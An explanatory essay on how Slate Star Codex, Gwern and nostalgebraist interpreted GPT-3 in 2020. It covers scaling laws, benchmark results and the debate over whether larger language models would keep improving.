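# How Slate Star Codex read GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence that larger models would keep improving

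## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the measurement of scale

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), published in May 2020 by the San Francisco company OpenAI, described the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced a year earlier, had 1.5 billion parameters and almost the same design. Comparing the two therefore gave AI researchers evidence on a question they were already arguing about, which was how much a language model improves when its makers change little except its size.

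The blog Slate Star Codex took up that question on 10 June 2020. Its author, an American psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander, covered medicine, statistics and politics, and had for years taken the risk from advanced AI seriously. In the post's opening, which also appears in the show notes of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), he disclaims expertise and says he is summarizing questions raised by others, mainly Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, and nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger. Their disagreement depends on a few measurements and how OpenAI made them.

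### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which most common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into pieces. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

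Training of this kind needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over billions of tokens is called pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over all tokens, and its unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token. At a probability of one in ten, the loss would be 2.30 nats, and guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable.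 After "she opened the", even a perfect model could not be sure whether the next word was "door", "letter" or "window".

Compute is the total arithmetic spent on training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about six operations per parameter for each training token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and GPT-2 in the tens.

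### From 1.5 to 17 billion parameters

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2 on 14 February, called it a "direct scale-up" of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The data consisted of 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. OpenAI feared misuse and at first published only a much smaller version. It then released larger ones in stages, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported the release of the full model that November.

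Radford and colleagues had trained models of four sizes, the smallest with 117 million parameters, and scores on most tests rose with size. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that a person needs a long stretch of context to guess it. The four models got 46.0, 55.5, 60.1 and 63.2 per cent right, in order of size, with no training on the test itself. Scores were often still very low. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent correctly, while the smallest model did no better than the 1 per cent scored by a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where". For that test, and for translation, the researchers had put a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what they wanted. The technique that gave the GPT-3 paper its title was already in use in 2019,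 though nobody had studied it systematically.

Other companies kept building larger models. *Megatron-LM* (2019), from the chipmaker Nvidia, described a model similar to GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, trained on 512 graphics processors. A month later, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) described Google's T5, which had 11 billion. Unlike GPT-2, T5 has one half that reads the input and another that writes the output, so only about half of its parameters process any one token. On 10 February 2020, Microsoft announced the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG as the largest language model yet published, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020).

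Doubt about scale was respectable when GPT-3 appeared, and results on the LAMBADA benchmark supported it. Nvidia's model had scored 66.5 per cent, and Microsoft's, at twice the size, scored 68.0. In the spring of 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues took that gain of 1.5 points as a sign of diminishing returns and concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote the remark and respond with GPT-3's scores, which were 76.2 per cent with no examples in the prompt and 86.4 per cent with several.

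### The forecast of January 2020

There was better quantitative evidence for the opposite expectation, that larger models would keep improving. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them also at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute grew, as long as the other two were not limiting. The fall followed a power law, which means that each doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion (about 5 per cent for parameters). Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end of their range, though they added that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

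Their paper also advised using most of any increase in compute for a larger model and only a little for more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models like GPT-3 to this advice, and Brown and colleagues cite the analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their contributions list credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains.

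The extrapolation was bold, since GPT-3 would be more than a hundred times larger than any model in the data behind the forecast. Loss continued to fall along the predicted curve over a further two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Most of the GPT-3 paper is about a separate question, whether lower loss would be useful for anything.

### Eight models and a prompt

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-3. The architecture is the same as GPT-2's except for one change to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Some layers use only part of the preceding text, which reduces computation.

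Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 still does not isolate the effect of size. The GPT-3 models could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, up from 1,024 for GPT-2, and they trained on a larger and more varied collection of text, made up of a filtered crawl of the web, two sets of books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of GPT-2's data. Comparing the eight GPT-3 models with one another is a better test. Each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture, so the differences between them come from size and the compute that size requires.

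The standard practice in 2020 was to take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, that is, to train it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Brown and colleagues did none of this. They put everything into the prompt and left the parameters alone. In the zero-shot condition the prompt holds an instruction and the question. In the one-shot condition it also holds one solved example, and in the few-shot condition as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. Here is a short prompt for one of their tasks, put together from two of their sample items:

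```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The model predicts the next tokens, as always. If it has picked up the pattern, those tokens spell "reciprocal". GPT-3 managed this task 8 per cent of the time from the instruction alone, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with a hundred. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so the model seems to get something from the examples themselves. Brown and colleagues leave open whether it learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from training, and they suspect that the answer varies from task to task.

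### What GPT-3 could and could not do

The result that best served the case for scale came from TriviaQA, a quiz of general knowledge. GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters, with nothing to look up. It scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on such questions, had scored 50.1, or 60.5 with an extra stage of training designed for question answering. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents had scored 68.0. The scores of the eight models, as Brown and colleagues report them, climb without a break:

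| Parameters | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | TriviaQA, several examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 268 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 71.2 |

The jump in the last row is less sudden than it looks, because that step multiplies the parameters by more than thirteen, while each earlier step multiplies them by two or three.

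A model trained on much of the web could score well by repeating memorised answers. Because of a bug, OpenAI had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers instead rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that showed no overlap with its training text. Its TriviaQA score barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.3.

In a rough comparison on the Natural Questions benchmark, GPT-2 scored 4.1 per cent and GPT-3 scored 29.9 per cent when given examples in the prompt, still below the 36.6 per cent reached by the specially trained T5. People were also shown news articles of about 200 words and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 76 per cent of the time when the machine was the smallest of the eight models, but only 52 per cent of the time when it was GPT-3, the largest, compared with the 50 per cent expected from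 guessing.

To summarize their results, Brown and colleagues averaged scores on 42 benchmarks and plotted the average against model size. The zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot averages all rise with size, and the few-shot average rises faster than the zero-shot one. They conclude that larger models make better use of examples, but warn that the figure is not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. The warning is fair, because the average mixes quizzes, where guessing scores nothing, with two-way choices, where guessing scores half. Individual tests do not always follow the pattern. On TriviaQA, examples raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter model by 15.7 points but raised the score of GPT-3, which already answered most of the questions correctly without them, by only 6.9.

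GPT-3 did badly on some benchmarks. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions from school English examinations, and on the high-school portion GPT-3 scored 45.5 per cent with no examples and 46.8 with several, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0. QuAC uses dialogues in which a student questions a teacher about a passage, and grades answers by their overlap with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 44.3 there, against 74.4 for the best system, and an early baseline that predates large models beat it by 13 points. Examples in the prompt hardly helped on either benchmark. Brown and colleagues suggest that reading only from left to right puts a model at a disadvantage on tasks that require rereading a passage or comparing two pieces of text, but they did not test this by training a model that reads in both directions.

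The ANLI results are harder to interpret. The test gives the model two statements and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers selected items that had fooled earlier systems. The seven smaller models all scored about 33 per cent, the level expected from guessing, with or without examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent on the test's three rounds, and the last score is almost halfway from guessing to the best fine-tuned system of the time. A reader could take these results as the first sign of an ability that more scale would bring out, or as a small gain for 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute.

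## What Slate Star Codex argued, and Gwern's case behind it

Scott Alexander did not choose between those two readings. In the first lines of "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast reproduces, he calls Gwern and nostalgebraist smart people whom he broadly trusts on AI, and he praises their work with GPT-2. Gwern had used it to write poetry, compose music and even play some chess. nostalgebraist had trained it on posts from a personal Tumblr blog and had it write for a Tumblr account. Despite this experience, they disagreed "pretty strongly" about what GPT-3 meant. Alexander writes that he does not know enough to resolve the disagreement, and he warns readers to expect a rather incoherent post.

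He is definite that GPT-3 contains no revolutionary advance over GPT-2 and is "just much bigger". He adds that OpenAI's researchers are open about this, since they wanted to test how GPT-like networks scale. Before going into details, he gives readers an impression with writing samples, starting with GPT-2's attempt at an article.

His description could support either side of the argument. In late May, nostalgebraist (2020) had used nearly the same words, calling GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" under a heading about its mundanity. But the lack of novelty made GPT-3 more interesting to anyone who wanted to know what size does.

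Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022 that the GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020 to no fanfare and much scoffing. Alexander's post followed thirteen days later, about when OpenAI began to give outsiders access to the model; Gwern was experimenting with it that June. Most readers still had only the tables, curves and samples that OpenAI had published and could not check claims with their own prompts, so Alexander was judging a paper more than a product. He took the blog offline later that month in a dispute with the *New York Times* over the use of his real name. Gwern's newsletter for January 2021 records Alexander's return under the title Astral Codex Ten.

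### From size to forecast

Together with the results in the GPT-3 paper, Alexander's description supports an argument in six steps:

1. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2.
2. It has 117 times as many parameters.
3. It predicts text better and scores higher on most tests.
4. Its loss lies close to the curve that smaller models had traced, with no visible levelling off.
5. Companies and governments could afford far more compute than GPT-3 used.
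6. A still larger model, with the compute to match, would therefore probably be better again.

Alexander states as fact that GPT-3 has the same design as GPT-2 and differs in size. Brown and colleagues measured the better scores and the curve that had not levelled off. The eight GPT-3 models show the same pattern when compared with each other, so the argument does not rest only on the imperfect comparison with GPT-2. Gwern's claim that the compute is affordable rests on cost estimates.

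The conclusion is an extrapolation that rests mostly on the curve not having bent. The curve showed "no visible levelling off" up to 3,640 petaflop/s-days, but it could still flatten beyond that, and Kaplan and colleagues had written that it must do so at some point. Still, the extrapolation was better founded than most. OpenAI's eight models covered a 1,400-fold range of compute, and on a logarithmic scale, a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would extend the line by less than its existing length. Kaplan and colleagues had also published their curve in January, before GPT-3's loss was reported in May and turned out to be close to it, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to results already known.

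Other readers drew the same conclusion. *Why GPT-3 Matters*, on downes.ca, says that perhaps the model's most impressive feature is that its performance rose smoothly instead of reaching a plateau, and infers that larger models would do better still.

However, "better" here can mean either lower loss or higher scores on particular tests. Loss falls along the smooth curve, but test scores improve less regularly, as the seven models that scored at about chance on ANLI had shown. A person could accept that loss would keep falling while doubting that anything useful would come of it. Whether the process leads to general intelligence is a further question.

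Alexander vouches for the description of the model but withholds judgment on its implications. He was openly sympathetic to the idea behind the forecast, and in 2019 he had published a post that presented GPT-2 as a step toward general intelligence. But it was Gwern who made the forecast and defended it at length.

### A sceptic changes his mind

Gwern (2020) first made his case in his monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News*, under a heading that included the words "Deep Theory". By the time he emailed the newsletter on 6 June, he had edited and expanded the GPT-3 discussion so much that he directed subscribers to his website instead of including the text. He later moved the discussion to its own page.

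Gwern has kept revising that page, so it mixes his first reaction with later thoughts. In one passage he says that Jukebox, a music generator OpenAI released at the end of April 2020, appeared "just weeks ago", so that passage dates from May or June. Other remarks are dated October 2020, December 2020 and October 2025, and an appendix discusses a robot system from 2022. The long explanation of why predicting text should produce intelligence is undated and may be later than Alexander's post.

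In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern says he had expected OpenAI's next model to have closer to 100 billion parameters. The previous year's large models, including Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG, had made him think that improvement was starting to slow as models grew, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion. Bisk and colleagues had drawn much the same conclusion from LAMBADA scores. GPT-3 then went well past that size, and Gwern saw no change in the rate of improvement. Gains had neither stopped nor begun to require impossible amounts of compute.

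This expectation shows that GPT-3's result could have counted against scaling even for its best-known advocate, though Gwern reports the expectation only in hindsight and it does not make the curve any straighter. The doubts came from comparing models that different companies had built with different data and methods, while the forecast came from OpenAI's controlled series, in which little varied except scale. GPT-3's loss agreed with the controlled series, and Gwern has since scorned attempts to infer trends from scattered published scores.

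His change of mind began before 2020. He writes that when he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, the idea that computing power would bring intelligence seemed to him like numerology. He later came to think that Hans Moravec, among others, had been right. Moravec, a roboticist, argued in 1998 that hardware sets the pace of AI. He wrote that research on intelligent machines had stalled for thirty of its first fifty years because it lacked computing power. Moravec expected affordable machines to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human brain in the 2020s.

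Moravec's view implies that an experiment can fail for lack of computing power, and a story from Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, gives an example. As a graduate student at Berkeley around 1981, Norvig heard Geoffrey Hinton speak about neural networks and built one with fellow students. It solved some toy problems, but on the first real one it ran overnight and then for another day without reaching a solution, and the students returned to older methods. Gwern estimates that the whole attempt used as much arithmetic as a 2020 graphics processor performs in 0.8 milliseconds, a scale at which the idea could hardly have worked.

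On its own, that reasoning can be used to excuse every failure, since one can always say the network was too small and try a bigger one. The loss curve made it testable in 2020 because it gave a predicted loss for each model size, which the next model could fail to match.

### The blessings of scale

"Blessings of scale" is Gwern's name for the observation that many faults of neural networks shrink or disappear when the model, the data and the compute all grow. He argues that a network that fails at a problem with a few thousand examples may solve it easily with millions or billions, and that training often becomes more stable as well. In most research, by contrast, problems get harder as they get larger.

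His evidence comes from many fields besides language. In CoinRun and Procgen, which use video games with computer-generated levels, agents that practised on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and did worse on others, while agents that practised on thousands began to cope with new levels. OpenAI trained Dactyl, a robot hand, in millions of simulations with randomly altered conditions, and the network learned to probe its surroundings and adjust its behaviour during each run, though nobody had built a component to do this. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher who had seen systems learn to adapt in a similar way, said of the effect, "You can't stop it." BigGAN, an image generator of a notoriously unstable type, became stable when trained on a very large set of images.

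Gwern counts GPT-3's use of examples in the prompt as the most important of these blessings. He calls it meta-learning, or learning to learn. Because the training text contains so many kinds of task, he argues, a model does better by learning a general way to pick up patterns than by storing each one separately. In his view, GPT-2 was too small or had not trained for long enough to do this, but GPT-3 could. Once he could use GPT-3 himself, in June, he called it "qualitatively different" from GPT-2. Without any fine-tuning, it wrote better poems than the version of GPT-2 he had fine-tuned on poetry.

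The two models differed less sharply than this suggests, since OpenAI had already prompted GPT-2 with solved examples, and it was unclear whether GPT-3 really learned from them. Gwern's comparison of poems is an experienced user's judgement, which is good evidence that GPT-3 was more useful but weaker evidence about how it worked internally.

He also suggests why scale should help. In his account, a large network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, each a possible way of predicting the data. Those that have merely memorised some of the data make conflicting predictions that average out, so the network as a whole favours simple solutions. But networks are "lazy", in that the sub-models that memorise or rely on superficial cues are the quickest to learn. If the network is small or there is little data, those sub-models dominate when training ends.

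Gwern uses arithmetic as an example of how more data changes this. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers has only 8,100 entries, so memorising works well. For two five-digit numbers, the table has 8.1 billion entries and takes up far more space than the rule for carrying digits. With enough varied examples, the simplest sub-model that still predicts the text well is one that does addition. Gwern expects the change to be abrupt in some cases, after a long period in which memorising was good enough.

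This account is plausible, but in 2020 it was mostly conjecture. Gwern says that researchers were still debating why large networks generalise, and he presents his answer as a mixture of several lines of work. His list of the blessings of scale covers successes, and he doesn't count the cases in which more scale did little, so readers can't use the list to estimate how often more scale will help.

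These observations lead him to what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. A weaker version, which he attributes to DeepMind, also treats compute as important, but holds that researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a mind and assemble the parts. If the strong version is true, progress depends mainly on whether someone will pay for larger networks, rather than on the new ideas that the weak version requires.

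On whether GPT was part of a future general intelligence, Gwern answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part". Even his "strong" scaling hypothesis does not claim that predicting text is enough. He borrows a comparison from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing and learning from rewards is the cherry on top. He thought GPT-3 suggested that the cake was finally rising. The future system he imagines has a hundred times the size and a hundred times the data. It also learns from video and other media, receives labelled training, and is part of an agent that plans and learns by trial and error on thousands of tasks. He asked whether such schemes would soon seem ordinary, and in October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes."

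### The last fraction of a bit

Gwern's "pretraining thesis" is his explanation of why a program that predicts the next piece of text would come to reason. He follows a model through its training and looks at what it still gets wrong at each stage.

He measures loss in bits per character, so his figures are not comparable with a loss in nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token usually covers several characters. One bit is the cost of giving the right answer a probability of one half. His numbers are illustrations, drawn from watching small networks learn to write one character at a time:

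| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every possible byte is equally likely | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
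| Human readers, for comparison | about 0.7 |

The early gains are large and easy. Learning that *e* is more common than *z*, and that a space appears about every five characters, removes three of the eight bits per character. Later gains are harder and look smaller. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that hasn't learned gender might write "he" instead, and every human reader would notice. But a model that chooses between the two pronouns at random loses only one bit at that point. The full sentence has 73 characters, so getting the pronoun right reduces the average loss by about 0.014 bits per character.

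More serious errors can add even less to the average. A story may describe a character as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. It may have ice cream melt in a freezer, or be inconsistent about which of a dozen dinner guests is deceiving which. Such mistakes ruin a text for its readers, but the passages that expose them are rare. An error that adds one bit every 10,000 characters, or about 1,700 words, raises the average by a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

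Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit of prediction loss are the valuable ones to eliminate. What people write depends on the causes, objects and other minds in the world they write about. A model learns the easy regularities first. Any loss that remains above the human level must come from things that people understand and the model does not, so the model has to learn them to keep improving. He ends with a thought experiment about a model that could predict the next character of any text as well as the reader could, whether in a conversation, a mathematics lesson or a quiz about ice cream. He asks on what grounds anyone could say that such a model did not understand.

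He adds a comparison with human lives, in which nearly everyone performs nearly all everyday actions, such as walking downstairs or picking up a mug, about equally well. People differ in rare decisions, and one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison. That difference would barely change an average over all actions.

The argument is strong for a predictor that is perfect, or at least as good as a person, because it is hard to see how a system could answer every possible trick question in print without something worth calling understanding. It is less secure for real models whose loss is still falling, because loss is an average. A model can lower it by learning to reason or by learning more surnames, dates and song lyrics, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

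The size of the remaining gap is uncertain too. The human figure goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 asked people to guess the next character of a text and estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. By 1996 a program that only counted sequences of characters had reached 1.46. Grammar, common sense and knowledge of the world together therefore account for less than 0.2 bits per character if the top of Shannon's range is right, and almost 0.9 if the bottom is. For Gwern the smaller number would strengthen the point, because all of those abilities would then depend on a very small improvement in prediction.

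### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern says the thesis never convinced him, though he calls it "logically impeccable". He compares it to a magic trick in which a little information theory and a human benchmark go into a hat and intelligence comes out. Computer science has other methods that solve everything in principle. His examples of solutions that exist only in theory include AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Some such methods would need a computer bigger than the universe, and he asks why predicting text should be any different.

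He lists ways in which it might have failed:

- The world might not contain enough text. Signs of logical reasoning are faint and scattered, and a model might need countless petabytes to pick them out from the noise.
- Models might be hopelessly small, so that getting beyond surface patterns would take an absurd increase in scale.
- The architecture might be wrong for abstraction, in which case loss would stop falling at a poor level whatever anyone spent.
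- Training might go on working while the model took in ever more facts and never advanced to reasoning.

The worry about the supply of text follows from the thesis. If an error matters only once in 10,000 characters, the model gets only one chance in 10,000 characters to learn from it. The last fractions of a bit are telling because they depend on such rare errors, but that rarity also makes them slow and expensive to obtain.

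So Gwern thinks the argument from prediction could not settle the matter without an experiment, and in his case GPT-3 is that experiment. "But apparently, it would've worked fine," he writes after the list, and he thinks that even the older recurrent networks, which read text strictly in sequence, would probably have worked with enough compute and data.

That is more than the experiment had shown. GPT-3 was strong evidence that models need not be absurdly large to get beyond surface patterns, and that loss was still falling at 175 billion parameters. It was much weaker evidence that there would be enough text to train later models. It also didn't rule out a limit in the architecture, which Brown and colleagues themselves suspected. The results didn't settle whether GPT-3 was storing facts without reasoning either, because one of its best was on a general-knowledge quiz, where a model that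 mainly stored facts would also do well.

### Trillions of parameters

Gwern thought the next step was obvious if the curve had not bent: it would be "possible and useful" to train models with trillions of parameters. Using list prices, he estimated that GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million to train. A model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, using thousands of graphics processors and no better methods. A government could easily afford such sums, though they were large for a university. By the estimates he used, GPT-3 had taken only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. A model a hundred times as expensive as GPT-3 would cost one or two per cent of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. He called this a hardware overhang, meaning that far more compute was affordable than anyone was using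 for training.

He also expected the price to fall. Gwern's newsletter cites an OpenAI study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2020 researchers needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. He thought that the first version of anything is wasteful and that a thing is easier to make efficient once it exists.

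GPT-3 left plenty of room for improvement. It used a design from 2018, read in only one direction and learned only from text. Gwern complained that this text was "random Internet HTML", with no scientific papers in PDF form, though it also included two collections of books. He also thought the published scores were too low. GPT-3 reads text as tokens, which can split a long number into uneven chunks. Adding commas markedly improved its addition of five-digit numbers, and Gwern blamed the same encoding for much of its trouble with scrambled words. He concluded more generally that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but never that it does not, a rule others have often repeated.

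The rule is logically sound but awkward as a standard of evidence, because it counts successes as evidence of the model's ability but attributes failures to the prompt. Applied without limit, it would make any claim about a hidden ability impossible to refute, so it works best with a specific fix that someone can test, like the commas.

Gwern predicted very little about what larger models would be able to do. Judging the graphs by eye, he guessed that models would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times the size of GPT-3. In WinoGrande, the model must use common sense to choose which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. He also extrapolated the loss towards human level, but called the exercise irresponsible. He said he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. He also said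 he did not know what future models would learn, and knew of nobody who did.

He thought this ignorance weakened the critics' position more than his own. He wrote that anyone still sure that general intelligence was decades away should say whether they had predicted GPT-3 in writing, and which task and which number would change their mind. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly what models of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do. The demand was fair, but his own case met it only in part. He had a formula for the loss and one rough guess about a benchmark, and he connected them with a conviction that abilities would improve as the loss fell.

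In May 2022 Gwern wrote that the scaling curves still had not bent, but he no longer expected parameter counts to multiply. DeepMind's researchers had by then found that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size. He predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model to use all its parameters on every token. In 2020 he had worried that scaling might not work, but now he worried more about hostile researchers, a weak economy and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that would wreck the factories making the chips. He still allowed that scaling might "finally disappoint" over the next two years.

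## The sceptics' readings

The sceptic in the disagreement that Alexander reported, nostalgebraist, liked language models a great deal. He had written at length about GPT-2 and thought it arguably a fundamental advance. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, which joins two Tumblr posts from late May 2020, he complained that OpenAI had used an enormous model to make a point GPT-2 had already made. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, complained that summer that GPT-3 understood next to nothing, and he had thought the same of GPT-2. Because the two men held opposite opinions of GPT-2, they dispute different parts of the case for scale.

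### The trouble with a bigger GPT-2

Before GPT-2, few people knew how much a transformer, the network design that all these models share, would improve if it were made much larger, but nostalgebraist wrote that by 2020 everybody knew. The GPT-3 paper traces the growth of transformers from 213 million parameters to 17 billion, and he thought the big models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft could just as well have been called GPT-3. In his view, OpenAI's model, with 175 billion parameters, showed the same thing "with bigger numbers".

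How much anyone learns from one more point on a known trend depends on what they expected. Gwern had thought that gains might fade around 100 billion parameters, so GPT-3 resolved an open question for him. nostalgebraist learned little from it because he had already assumed that a larger transformer would be a better transformer of the same kind.

nostalgebraist was harsher about few-shot learning. OpenAI had got GPT-2 to do standard tests with odd tricks, such as adding "tl;dr" after an article to get a summary. He had enjoyed this as a stunt. The scores were poor, but the model had not been trained for the tests. The GPT-3 paper made this kind of testing its focus, and he did not think the scores were good enough to justify that.

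His chief example was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests that researchers assembled because an earlier set had become too easy for transformers. With 32 solved examples of each task in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, according to Brown and colleagues. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 69.0 after routine fine-tuning.

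He also doubted that the examples taught the model much. If GPT-3 learned as it read, its score should keep rising as the prompt supplied more examples. The SuperGLUE plot he found showed a rise from no examples to one and then "a pretty flat line". Brown and colleagues read the same results more favourably, because GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the fine-tuned BERT-Large. In his second post, nostalgebraist admitted that he had overlooked another plot near the front of the paper, which showed examples steeply raising GPT-3's score on the unscrambling puzzle. He called this plot more impressive, but still thought OpenAI showed little interest in how learning proceeds over a text.

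One experiment did strike him, in which Brown and colleagues defined a made-up word for GPT-3 and asked for a sentence that used it. When told that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, the model wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Psychologists give children tests like this, and earlier language programs had struggled with them. He complained that OpenAI reported only six trials, all successful, while giving around forty less interesting tasks proper samples and plots against model size. The complaint is fair, because a model that succeeded only 61 per cent of the time would still get six out of six about one time in twenty, and without results for the smaller models nobody could tell whether size mattered.

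These objections rested on a question about what a model could learn from a few examples. OpenAI's arithmetic tests put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach a model that the first 49 had not. The argument was that either GPT-3 could already add and the examples only prompted it to do so, or it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar system from the prompt, which would be astonishing and would need better evidence.

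### The quarrel on LessWrong

nostalgebraist also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum whose members had worried about advanced AI for years, and it got a rough reception. Gwern answered that half the graphs in the paper compared prompts with different numbers of examples, and that the rest of the essay amounted to boredom with the usual benchmarks. When nostalgebraist asked what the paper's main significance was, Gwern accused him of feigning ignorance, since anyone could see what the curves implied for AI risk and for OpenAI's plans. nostalgebraist said that he had asked in earnest, and that exchange ended there.

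Another commenter objected, more persuasively, that it is easy to be unsurprised after the event, and asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of 175 billion parameters. He replied that he would have extended the trend through GPT-2, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG, and would have expected prompted scores to rise too but stay well behind fine-tuned ones. That is roughly what happened, but he gave only a direction, without numbers. Gwern's forecasts of ability were hardly more exact.

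They then argued over the graphs for individual tests. nostalgebraist thought that on many tests, including most of the reading-comprehension ones, GPT-3's few-shot score had nearly levelled off well below the scores of the fine-tuned systems. The average over all the tests rose steadily and hid this. His critic pointed to tests on which the smaller models had made no progress and GPT-3 suddenly improved, and suggested that the flat curves might also turn upward at some larger size. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise.

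Each was right about some of the disputed tests. CommitmentBank has just 56 questions in its development set, so luck can move a score by several points. But on the third round of ANLI, GPT-3 beat guessing by about seven points, more than five times the standard deviation of 1.2 that Brown and colleagues gave, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

nostalgebraist compared himself to a dog owner who criticises a bad study of empathy in dogs and finds that everyone takes him for a sceptic about dogs. He had already seen GPT-2 use words with great subtlety. Fine-tuning was, to him, the proven way of getting at what a model knew, and he saw no reason why anyone with a real task would choose prompting, when a few days spent preparing labelled examples gave better results.

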